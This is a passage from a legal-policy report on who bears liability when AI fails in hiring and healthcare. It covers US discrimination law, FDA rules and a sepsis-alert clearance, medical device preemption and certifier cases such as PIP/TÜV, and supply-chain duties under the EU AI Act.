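Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that existing law helps create the gap, because it assigns liability to employers on the assumption that they control the whole hiring process. This helps the rejected applicant, since an employer can be liable for disparate impact it neither intended nor understood, and can't escape liability by delegating the work. If the bank's process advances women at 72 percent of the rate for men, the bank has to justify the process as necessary for the job, whichever vendor caused the difference. The federal statute on race and sex discrimination lets a plaintiff challenge a hiring process as a whole if its elements can't be separated for analysis. In Mobley's case, Judge Lin accepted that the use of algorithmic screening tools was a specific enough practice to challenge. The vendors' dispute over whose component failed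 then mainly affects who reimburses the bank. Colorado's AI law addresses this question of divided fault.

State legislatures have reinforced the employer's responsibility. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

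Older applicants have less protection. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the age discrimination statute lets employees, but not outside applicants, sue over disparate impact. In the states those courts cover, the 58-year-old would have to prove intent or rely on a state law such as Illinois's.

Elsewhere, the applicant's main problem is evidence. Claims Journal notes that there have been few lawsuits over hiring software, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing that an employer used it. Applicants were supposed to learn this from New York's notice, so one who never receives it may miss her chance to sue as well as her chance to ask for another selection process. Even if she knows about the software, she needs selection rates by age from the bank's own process. The city's audit doesn't include them, and the bank may never have recorded its applicants'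 ages.

Most existing law therefore imposes a duty not to discriminate and liability for breaching it, but does much less to ensure that anyone measures the combined system. A legislature could fix this without changing who is liable by requiring employers to keep records of every stage of hiring and to test the whole process for discrimination, including age discrimination.

The agent theory would help the applicant if the bank were bankrupt or unaware of what the model did, because she could sue the model's developer. It probably wouldn't reach the company that sold the bank its bias monitor or the auditor who calculated the 0.94, because the bank didn't delegate hiring decisions to either of them. If either carelessly missed a disparity, the bank might have a claim under its contract, up to the cap, but the applicant would have to sue the bank or the developer.

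## Medical device software: intended use, approval and who is sued

Hospitals buy AI on much the same terms as the bank, but medical device law requires a single named manufacturer to answer to the regulator for the whole product, including the parts that other firms wrote. That duty applies only to medical devices, and whether software is one depends largely on what its maker says it is for.

### How a stated purpose turns software into a device

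Under US law a medical device is, roughly, a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers the intended use from the maker's labels, advertising and design, among other evidence. A program that charts a runner's pulse for training is normally not a device, but it becomes one if the company sells it to detect irregular heartbeats, even if the code stays the same.

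The intended use also limits what the maker has to prove. A company that seeks clearance for use in adults doesn't have to show that its product works on children. Doctors may use it on a child anyway, and the maker's knowledge that they do doesn't by itself give the product a new intended use. This limit works much like a vendor's carve-out, except that the regulator reads it before the product goes on sale and the maker may not advertise the excluded use.

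In 2016 Congress took some software out of the definition. The exclusion covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals make decisions about a patient. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain the FDA's reading of the law. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment, or patterns in such signals.
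2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or published guidelines.
3. It supports or recommends decisions to a health professional, and does not direct them.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

The fourth criterion gives the main reason for the exclusion, which is that a doctor who can check a program's reasoning can treat it like a textbook. In its latest guidance, reissued on 29 January 2026, the FDA recommends that makers disclose what information the software uses, how they developed and tested it, and what information is missing for the patient in question. One of the agency's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, which its maker trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. It counts as a device because the maker doesn't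 tell doctors which parts of the record the program considers or which mattered most. A maker can therefore sometimes avoid regulation by explaining more, which is a sensible incentive.

Explaining a recommendation is not enough if the decision is urgent. The FDA says clinicians under time pressure are unlikely to review the basis for a recommendation and are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions.

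The guidance replaced a stricter version from 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics including the chairman of the Senate health committee had argued that the FDA was adding conditions Congress never wrote. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy can cover a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not one that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours. The first program is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy without asking Congress.

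EU law also starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose but has no equivalent exclusion. The EU Court of Justice held in 2017 that software that checks a patient's data for dangerous drug interactions is a medical device, while the FDA lists the same function among its examples of software that is not a device.

### A sepsis alert and the four criteria

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each year, at least 350,000 American adults who develop it die during their hospital stay, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, and each hour of delay in treatment can reduce survival by 8 percent. Bayesian Health, a company built on Johns Hopkins University research, sells software that monitors patients for sepsis. The program uses 115 kinds of information from the patient's electronic record, recalculates within an hour of new data arriving,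 and may display the flag "Sepsis Risk High".

| Criterion | What the product does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Monitors vital signs and laboratory results continuously | Probably fails, because the FDA treats hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as a pattern |
| 2. Medical information | Reads complaints, past illnesses, test results and medications | Single results pass, but a pattern of vital signs would not |
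| 3. Supports a decision | Shows one flag and no alternatives | Fails |
| 4. Independent review | Lists factors that may explain the flag, but the decision is urgent | Fails |

Failing one criterion would be enough to keep the product under device law. The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm, which fails the third and fourth criteria. The new leniency towards single recommendations wouldn't exempt the product, because it would still have to meet the fourth criterion. Bayesian's statement of intended use warns that the flag "should not be used as the sole basis" for deciding whether a patient has sepsis. The warning doesn't take the product outside device law, but it could help the company in court if a nurse waits for a flag that never appears.

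The FDA (2026) cleared the product on 30 April through the 510(k) procedure, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The stricter procedure, premarket approval, requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Bayesian compared its software with Sepsis ImmunoScore, a product that doctors use when they already suspect sepsis.

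Bayesian's study covered 7,732 hospital visits, of which 233 involved sepsis. The software raised a flag within 24 hours of the onset in 185 of those 233 (79.4 percent). Bayesian had set a target in advance that the lower end of the margin of error should be above 80 percent, but it was 74.2 percent. The software did meet its target for patients without sepsis, leaving 89.5 percent of them unflagged. Only 221 of its 1,895 flags were correct, which is seven or eight false flags for each correct one. That is partly because only about 3 percent of the patients had sepsis, and even a fairly good test produces mostly false alarms when a disease is rare. The FDA decided that the product's overall performance was good enough.

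That may be a reasonable judgement, since a missed infection can be fatal and a false flag wastes only a few minutes. An earlier study of more than 764,000 hospital visits found that sepsis patients were 18 percent less likely to die when clinicians acted on the tool's alerts. But clinicians who respond to alerts may be less busy, or their patients' symptoms may be clearer, so the software may not be the only reason for the difference.

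A hospital can read this result before buying the software, whereas the bank had no such figure for its email guardrail. The FDA notes in its letter that it does not evaluate "contract liability warranties", so it formed no view on who should compensate the patients the software misses.

A product can also be a device in law without the FDA having reviewed it. Thirteen Cleveland Clinic hospitals were using Bayesian's software seven months before the FDA cleared it (Cleveland Clinic, 2025). MedTech Dive reported in 2024 that hospitals were using other sepsis tools without FDA review. One widely used tool, from the medical records company Epic, missed two-thirds of sepsis patients in a 2021 study at the University of Michigan. Clearance has commercial benefits. Hospitals that use Bayesian's product can now seek an additional payment from Medicare, according to epocrates. Colorado's AI law also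 exempts FDA-regulated devices.

### Parts the maker did not write

Bayesian tested its software under IEC 62304, an international standard for developing and maintaining medical software. Medical programs contain parts that somebody else wrote, such as a database or a free statistics library. Many of these parts are "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP), the standard's term for generally available software that wasn't developed for a medical device, or older software that lacks adequate development records.

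Suppose a sepsis program uses a free library to fill in missing laboratory values. The maker first assigns its software to a safety class according to the worst harm a failure could cause. A failure in class A can't injure anyone, one in class B could cause a minor injury, and one in class C could cause death or serious injury. A program that helps decide whether a patient gets urgent treatment would probably be in class C. The maker then has to deal with the library as follows:

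1. It records the library's name, supplier and exact version.
2. It specifies what the library must do, how well, and what hardware and other software it needs.
3. It works out how a failure in the library could harm a patient, and checks the supplier's published list of bugs for any that could cause one.
4. It adds protection where necessary, such as a warning when too many values are missing, and tests that the protection works.
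5. It repeats the analysis before adopting a new version.

The maker can't leave the library out of its safety case just because outsiders wrote it, though it doesn't have to read every line of the code. The volunteers who wrote the library take on no duties. Similarly, under ISO 13485, the quality standard on which the FDA now bases its rules for manufacturers, a company that outsources a process is still responsible for the result.

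If the bank's guardrail were a medical device, its maker would need its own procedure for learning of a new model and deciding whether the product was still safe. Under a SOC 2 carve-out, by contrast, the guardrail's seller could assume that its model supplier would warn it of changes.

A device maker can't always carry out this duty. A software library stays the same until the maker installs another version, but an AI model on a supplier's server can change overnight, and the supplier may publish no useful list of its faults. A device maker that depends on such a model needs a contract that fixes the version or guarantees notice of changes. If it can't get one, it should use a different model, because the regulator will still hold it responsible for the device.

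### Whom an injured patient can sue

In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello teaches liability with a hypothetical case. A hospital's software scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts a nurse, Ms. Dee, when the risk of sepsis reaches 25 percent. Before the hospital adopted the software, nurses checked every patient at the start of a shift. Suppose the hospital has dropped that check, the software never puts the risk for Ms. Dee's patient Mr. Park above 20 percent, and he dies of sepsis.

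His family could sue the clinicians for malpractice. They would have to show that the care fell below what a competent colleague would have provided, and that better care would have saved him. If Mr. Park had a high fever and falling blood pressure, the lack of an alert would be a weak excuse. The hospital is normally liable for employees such as Ms. Dee. Many doctors are independent contractors, and the hospital may not be liable for them unless it presented them to patients as its own. The family could also argue that the hospital itself was negligent in dropping the old check.

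Preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, may block a claim against the software's maker. Americans usually sue over injuries under state law, but a 1976 federal statute prohibits states from adding to or departing from the federal requirements for medical devices. The Supreme Court has had to decide when a jury's award would add to or depart from those requirements.

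In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The court let her sue even though the FDA had cleared the pacemaker through the 510(k) procedure. The agency had compared the device with an older one but had not required any particular design, so a jury could find the design unsafe without contradicting the agency.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter with premarket approval burst during an operation on Charles Riegel's heart after his doctor inflated it beyond the limit on the label. The court rejected the claims about the catheter's design and labelling by eight votes to one. A maker can't change an approved design or label in ways that affect safety without the FDA's permission, and a jury demanding a safer version would be adding a requirement to the FDA's. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements, for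 example by departing from the approved design.

| How the software reached the market | What the FDA reviewed | Can a patient sue the maker? |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded decision support | Nothing | Yes, but the maker can argue that the clinician was supposed to check |
| 510(k) clearance | Whether it is equivalent to an existing device | Usually |
| Premarket approval | Whether the device itself is safe and effective | Mostly only if the maker broke an FDA requirement |

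If Mr. Park's software came to market the way Bayesian's did, his family could probably sue under *Lohr*. The maker could still argue that the FDA's specific rules for sepsis software bar particular claims. In 1997 a federal appeals court accepted that kind of argument from a tampon maker, because the FDA had prescribed what the packaging must say about toxic shock.

Another defence is the learned intermediary doctrine. In most states, the maker of a prescription device has to warn the doctor, not the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risks. If the maker had told the hospital that its software misses one case in five, the family would have a weak claim that it should also have told Mr. Park. The doctrine doesn't excuse a faulty design or a warning that understates the danger. It also fits hospital software less well than it fits drugs, since the purchasing committee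 may have read the warning while Ms. Dee saw only a screen with no flag on it.

Contracts then affect who pays. In a hold-harmless clause, a hospital agrees not to hold the software company responsible for certain losses, and often to cover claims that others bring against the company. Koppel and Kreda objected in the medical journal JAMA in 2009 that such clauses could leave clinicians liable even when they had followed the vendor's instructions. A task force of the American Medical Informatics Association later called the clauses unethical if they excuse vendors from responsibility for defects in their software.

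Mr. Park's family never signed the contract, so the clause doesn't stop them from suing the software company. But the hospital might have to reimburse the company for its losses. If the family sued only the hospital, the hospital might be unable to recover anything from the company, even if a programming error had caused the death.

Hospitals can refuse such terms. Mello advises them to push back on vendors' disclaimers and seek indemnities, according to Stanford Medicine. She proposes that the developer pay for errors in the software's output and the hospital pay for misuse or poor installation. The developer and the hospital might still dispute who would pay in Mr. Park's case, because the software gave a wrong estimate and the hospital chose to rely on it alone.

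### What happened in 51 software cases

Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software. Some of the 51 were unrelated to medicine, and the rest fell into three groups.

In one group of cases, defective software for managing care or resources had harmed patients. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court upheld a claim that a confusing screen had led doctors to believe they had scheduled treatment when they had not. Another group concerned software inside devices such as surgical robots and infusion pumps. These patients often lost because they could show that the software had malfunctioned but not which design flaw was to blame.

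The remaining group involved doctors who consulted software before deciding. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), a heart-screening program classified a young man with a family history of heart defects as "normal", and he died weeks later. The court let the case against the physicians go to trial, on the argument that they should have questioned the result. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence gave physicians the final decision. The developer was also not a "healthcare provider" under state law.

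The bank's vendor contracts did not affect the rejected applicant's rights, but in *Sampson* a licence between the developer and its customer helped to defeat a claim by the family of a patient who was not a party to it. Other courts have allowed negligence claims against developers, so the same licence term may protect a developer in one state but not in another.

The 51 decisions show what injured patients have difficulty proving. Courts have hesitated to apply product liability law to software because it isn't a physical object. The EU's new Product Liability Directive removes that doubt. Most states also require a patient to describe a safer alternative design, which is hard to do for a model whose workings are hidden. The sample can't show how often patients lose, because cases that settle early, or that no lawyer will take, don't produce a decision, and few of the 51 concerned modern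 AI.

Mello concludes in Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) that a bad model nobody can explain may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that a lawyer can explain to a jury. If she is right, liability law gives developers a reason to keep their models opaque, even though the FDA's fourth criterion rewards openness.

Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* still finds little case law on how to divide liability among developers, hospitals and clinicians. Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn* quotes a co-author on a 2025 JAMA report, who warned that the parties may blame one another and may already have shifted liability by contract. Mello, another co-author, expects courts to cope eventually but says the early inconsistency will raise costs for everyone.

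*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises American experiments in which mock jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice than for following it. These results suggest that clinicians may come under pressure to follow the software. In *Sampson*, though, the physicians faced trial because they had accepted the software's answer. Doctors therefore can't avoid liability simply by always agreeing with the software or always ignoring it.

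### Suing the certifier: PIP and TÜV Rheinland

If the manufacturer can't pay, patients may try to sue whoever certified the device. In the United States, the FDA reviews devices, and patients can rarely sue it because the federal government is largely immune from suits over its agencies' policy judgements. In the EU, makers of riskier devices hire a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check compliance with EU rules.

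Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland in 1997 to assess its quality system and the implants' design file, which specified an approved medical silicone. TÜV was not hired to test implants from the factory. Its auditors made eight visits up to 2008, all announced in advance.

PIP filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone, and its staff hid the evidence before audits. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the company's implants. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison. The company was insolvent, and its insurance covered only harm suffered in France. The EU Court of Justice held in 2020 that the EU's general ban on nationality discrimination did not prohibit that limit.

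Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. German judges asked the EU court what a notified body owes to patients. The court answered in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court added that certification is meant partly to protect patients. National law determines whether a careless notified body must compensate them.

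Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because nothing in her case showed that TÜV had reason to be suspicious. In another PIP case in 2020, the court held that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients, and told the lower court to reconsider whether TÜV had done its job.

A French commercial court in Toulon ruled against TÜV in 2013, an appeal court reversed the ruling in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned that reversal in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021, which allowed many of the women in the case to claim compensation. One of the main arguments against TÜV concerned PIP's purchasing records. PIP had bought too little of the approved silicone to fill all the implants it was selling, and an auditor could have noticed this by comparing purchases with sales.

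TÜV argued that it had done the checks the rules required and that PIP had deceived it too. This defence has some force, since certifiers, like software vendors, can't afford unlimited liability. But a certifier can compare a manufacturer's purchases with its sales without guaranteeing anything. In response to the SOC 2 scandal, the AICPA similarly told reviewers to compare several files instead of examining one. The result for the women depended heavily on where they sued, although the fraud, the auditor and the EU rules were the same.

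The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples. Manufacturers must have enough financial cover for their potential liability, given the size of the company and the risk of the device. If a manufacturer outside the EU neglects its duties, its representative in the EU is jointly and severally liable with it for defective devices. Patients can then sue someone in the EU, an option the bank's rejected applicant might not have if the developer were abroad.

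### The arguments for shielding makers and trusting clinicians

The best argument for preemption is that the FDA considers every patient a device might help, while a jury sees one person the device has injured. A verdict against a useful heart device could lead its maker to withdraw it, and other patients would lose its benefits. Manufacturers would also find it hard to satisfy fifty states with different ideas of a safe design. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented in *Riegel*, replied that Congress had passed the 1976 statute to protect patients after a contraceptive device injured thousands of women. She found no sign that Congress had also meant to take away patients' right to sue.

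The argument for preemption is strong if the FDA examined the feature that caused the injury, and much weaker if the danger emerged only after approval. Even in the first case, showing that the maker should not be blamed does not justify making the patient bear the cost. In 1986, Congress created a compensation fund for injuries from childhood vaccines, paid for by a tax on each dose. Injured people must generally apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer. No such fund exists for patients injured by approved devices.

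Defenders of the decision-support exclusion rely on the doctor's training. In Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis, Stroke*, Thompson, an industry lawyer, objects that the FDA must have "a very low view of healthcare professionals" if it thinks software can direct them. He was criticising the 2022 guidance, but the point still applies. Regulation also takes time and money. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Responding to a discussion paper on generative AI that the FDA (2026) published in August, the Chamber asks the agency to leave alone any software that falls outside the legal definition of a device.

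Mello and her co-authors want the FDA to oversee more AI, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* (2025). RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic hospitals develop and use themselves, instead of regulating it as a commercial device or leaving it unregulated.

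Doctors can reject bad advice, as Thompson says, but that doesn't show how often they do. The exclusion still lets patients sue a developer, but it requires the developer to design its product so that a clinician can check its advice. The developer can then argue in court that the clinician should have caught the mistake, even though the clinician had a few minutes to review the advice and the developer had years to test the product. If a judge reasons as the court did in *Sampson*, the patient may be left with a claim only against the clinician.

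The exclusion would be fairer if it required evidence that clinicians catch a program's mistakes. Before selling such a program, a developer could give clinicians 200 test cases, 20 of them with wrong recommendations, and publish how many of the 20 they caught in the time they normally have. If they caught 18, the developer would have good reason to rely on their judgement, but if they caught only five, the FDA should treat the program as a device.

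## The EU AI Act: duties along the supply chain and the first filings

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It extends the product-safety approach of medical device law to software that helps make decisions affecting people's lives, such as who gets a job or a loan. Each "high-risk" system has a provider that answers to regulators for the whole product. Most providers will assess their own products, though, and the main duties don't begin until December 2027.

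Suppose the bank also hires in Frankfurt, using the same screening model and bias monitor. The Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use, so the developer is the provider of a high-risk system and the bank is its deployer.

### What the developer declares and what the bank must do

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, shows how the Act divides the duties. Before selling the model, the developer must identify its risks, examine the training data for bias, test the model against thresholds set in advance, and write technical documentation and instructions for use. The developer then takes responsibility for compliance by drawing up an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the model meets the Act's requirements. A named person signs the declaration, and the developer keeps it for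 ten years and files a copy in an EU database.

Unlike a SOC 2 report, which can carve out a supplier, a declaration of conformity covers the whole system. A developer that bought its résumé parser from another firm must still declare that the complete product meets the requirements. As with medical devices, the product's stated purpose limits what the developer has to prove. If the model is meant to rank applicants for office jobs, the developer does not have to show that it works well for warehouse jobs, but it must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

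The bank signs no declaration. Under Article 26 it must:

- follow the instructions and put competent people with real authority in charge of oversight;
- make sure the data it feeds in are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them;
- monitor the model and, if it has reason to think the model presents a risk, stop using it and tell the seller and the authorities;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
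- tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them.

The Act lets a financial institution meet its monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. Those rules cover a bank's management in general, so they may not prompt the bank to compare how its hiring software scores older and younger applicants. The bank also doesn't have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it uses hiring software, though it would for a credit-scoring model.

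Regulators will be able to fine either company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

### Most providers assess themselves

Before signing the declaration, the developer completes a procedure called internal control, which involves no outsiders. The developer verifies that its quality system follows the Act's rules, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product match that documentation. This procedure applies to seven of the eight areas on the Act's list, including employment, education and credit. In the eighth, biometrics, the developer needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied official technical standards.

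There are decent reasons for this. Vendors update hiring software often, and few outside bodies know how to test it. The authorities can demand the documentation at any time, and the European Commission can extend outside assessment to more areas without a new law. But the buyer of a hiring model will get only the developer's account of its performance, whereas the FDA reviewed Bayesian's sepsis study before clearing the product. How far anyone can trust the declaration will depend on how often authorities ask for the documentation. Even when they do, they may overlook problems, as New York City's agency apparently did with published bias audits.

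A provider can also conclude that its product is not high-risk even though its use is on the list. Article 6(3) allows this if the product poses no significant risk and meets at least one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
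4. It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the developer of a model that scores applicants can't use this exemption. The seller of a résumé parser might be able to use it by arguing that turning documents into a standard format is a narrow procedural task. The seller would have to write down its reasoning and register the parser in the EU database.

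The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July, made that entry less useful. The seller must still register which of the four conditions it relies on, but no longer has to include a short summary of its grounds. The legislators justified the change as a way to cut costs, though it saves very little because the seller must write the full assessment anyway. Authorities can still request that assessment, but buyers and applicants can no longer check the reasoning.

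The reasons matter because a parser that deletes old jobs can look like a harmless formatting tool until someone combines it with a ranking model. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines cover interconnected AI systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That could stop a vendor from splitting a hiring system into parts that each seem trivial. That safeguard works less well when the parts come from different firms, because the parser's seller may not know which ranking model its customers use.

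### How a buyer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, the bank takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. It also takes them over if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk, which is the easiest of the three to do by accident.

Suppose the bank buys a general-purpose writing assistant, and a recruiter in Frankfurt uses it to rank résumés. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), who counts as the provider depends on how the seller has described the product. If the seller presents the assistant as suitable for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them, and the seller is the provider. If all the seller's materials clearly exclude hiring, the bank has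 changed the purpose and becomes the provider.

The exclusion has to be genuine, so a line in the terms of service doesn't help a seller whose advertisements or examples promote the excluded use. This is stricter than contract law usually is, and it would apply to a vendor that demonstrates résumé ranking at a trade fair but forbids it in the small print. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version won't bind the courts. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

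Normally, the original seller must help the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. But a seller that has clearly specified that its product is not to become a high-risk system does not have to provide any of this. The bank would then have to document and test a system it didn't build, with no right to information from the seller.

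The exemption is fair to a seller that never wanted the hiring business. The bank chose to use the product for hiring, and if it can't get the information it needs, it should buy one made for that purpose. The law leaves no gap, because the bank has the duties and can be fined. But the rule rewards sellers for excluding uses they could help make safe, and a bank that doesn't notice what its recruiter is doing won't carry out the duties.

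### What suppliers must put in writing

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any firm whose AI model, tool, service, component or process it uses in that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. If the screening model depends on another company's parser, the agreement might require the parser's maker to report its error rate for scanned résumés and warn the provider before changing the software. The rule exempts suppliers that publish free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

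This could reduce the ignorance that Cobbe and colleagues described, at least between neighbours in the chain. But it doesn't oblige the parser's maker to know who labelled its training data. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles the Act defines.

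The July amendments added fines for breaking these rules, but only for "providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator lists deployers, importers, distributors and a few others, but not firms that only supply a component. The maker of an AI parser is a provider of an AI system, so a regulator could fine it. A company that sells only labelled data or a testing service is probably neither a provider nor an operator. It must still make the agreement, but if the agreement is missing, the regulator may be able to fine only its customer.

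### Where a bias monitor or guardrail fits

The Act has no category for oversight tools, so their sellers' duties depend on how a tool works, what it is for and who installs it. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. A monitor that divides one selection rate by another and sends an alert when the ratio falls below 0.80 follows a rule that a programmer wrote, so it is probably ordinary software. A guardrail that uses a language model to check whether an email contains medical information is an AI system.

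| Tool | Likely status | What its seller owes under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based bias monitor that the bank buys | Ordinary software outside the developer's system | Nothing |
| The same monitor as part of the developer's product | A tool in a high-risk system | A written agreement with the developer |
| AI guardrail for outgoing email that the bank buys | An AI system, probably not high-risk | Little beyond supporting AI training for its own staff |
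| AI monitor that rates individual recruiters for bias | Probably a high-risk system | All the duties of a provider |
| AI guardrail that stops an infusion pump from giving a dangerous dose | A safety component of a medical device | A provider's duties, unless the pump's maker sells it under its own name and takes them on |

The monitor that rates recruiters can be high-risk even though it is meant to protect applicants, because the list of high-risk uses also includes evaluating employees' performance and behaviour. Rating individual recruiters probably counts as profiling, which would rule out the exemption for detecting patterns in past decisions.

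The email guardrail isn't a safety component, because the amended definition covers only risks to health, safety and property, and a leaked medical history harms someone's privacy.

The main weakness is in the first row, where the written agreement is between suppliers and the provider, so it doesn't cover a monitor that the bank buys separately and runs alongside the model. The bank must monitor the model, but the Act doesn't specify how accurate a purchased monitor must be or what its seller must disclose. If the monitor misses a disparity for six months, the seller is liable only under the contract, up to its liability cap.

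The amendments may also make outside bias monitoring harder. A new Article 4a lets banks and other deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, if this is strictly necessary to find and correct serious bias. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. A bank that sends its applicants' ethnicity to a vendor's servers could break that condition, though the vendor might argue that it is only acting on the bank's behalf. A monitor that runs on the bank's own computers is safer. Age and sex don't count as sensitive data under this rule, so it doesn't explain why the bank's monitor leaves out age. The article also doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

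Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company whose image generator could foreseeably produce such material must have reasonable and adequate safeguards, and the legislators name guardrails and content filters as examples. If the company that sells the image generator buys an inadequate guardrail from another firm, it has still broken the ban.

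### What companies can have filed by December 2026

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The amendments postponed them only days before that deadline, on 27 July according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the delay to the fact that the standards and other support companies need weren't ready.

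Hiring vendors don't have to write declarations of conformity yet, so any that exist are voluntary and nobody can use them to judge the Act. The amendments postponed the classification rules that the article on registration depends on, though not the article itself, so vendors probably don't have to register anything yet either.

Some products may never need a declaration. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. If the developer sells its first copy in November 2027, it can still sell the same design in 2030 without a declaration, and the bank has no duties under Article 26 when it uses that system. The exemption spares companies from redoing old work, and frequent updates will end it for many products. But a developer that keeps a biased design stays exempt, and could lose the exemption by redesigning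 its model to reduce the bias. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Most of the existing filings concern general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their makers have had duties since August 2025, though they have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale. The Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

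Some of these documents go to the public and others only to business customers or the Commission:

| Document | Who receives it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of training data | The public | Most individual works and smaller websites |
| Documentation for firms that build on the model | Those firms | A required list of test results |
| Safety and security framework | The Commission, and sometimes the public in summary | How a customer's finished product performs |

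Under the Commission's template for the training-data summary, a company names large public datasets, gives the amount of data in broad ranges, and lists the top 10 percent of scraped websites by volume of content. The company gives its name and contact details, but no executive has to sign the summary. The bank could learn from a summary that a model was trained partly on a jobs website, but not whether older applicants were well represented there.

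The documentation for business customers is more relevant to an oversight vendor. The firm that sells the email guardrail is entitled to information that gives it a good understanding of the underlying model's abilities and limits. The Act's minimum list covers the model's intended tasks, architecture, input formats and training data, as well as the acceptable-use policy, so the vendor also receives the model maker's restrictions on use. The list omits evaluation results, which are required in the documentation for regulators. The model maker must keep the documents up to date, which helps somewhat with the unannounced model change that no SOC 2 auditor tested, but the Act sets no notice period.

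Model makers can show how they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. In 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing commits a company to future conduct but creates no presumption that it complies with the law. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

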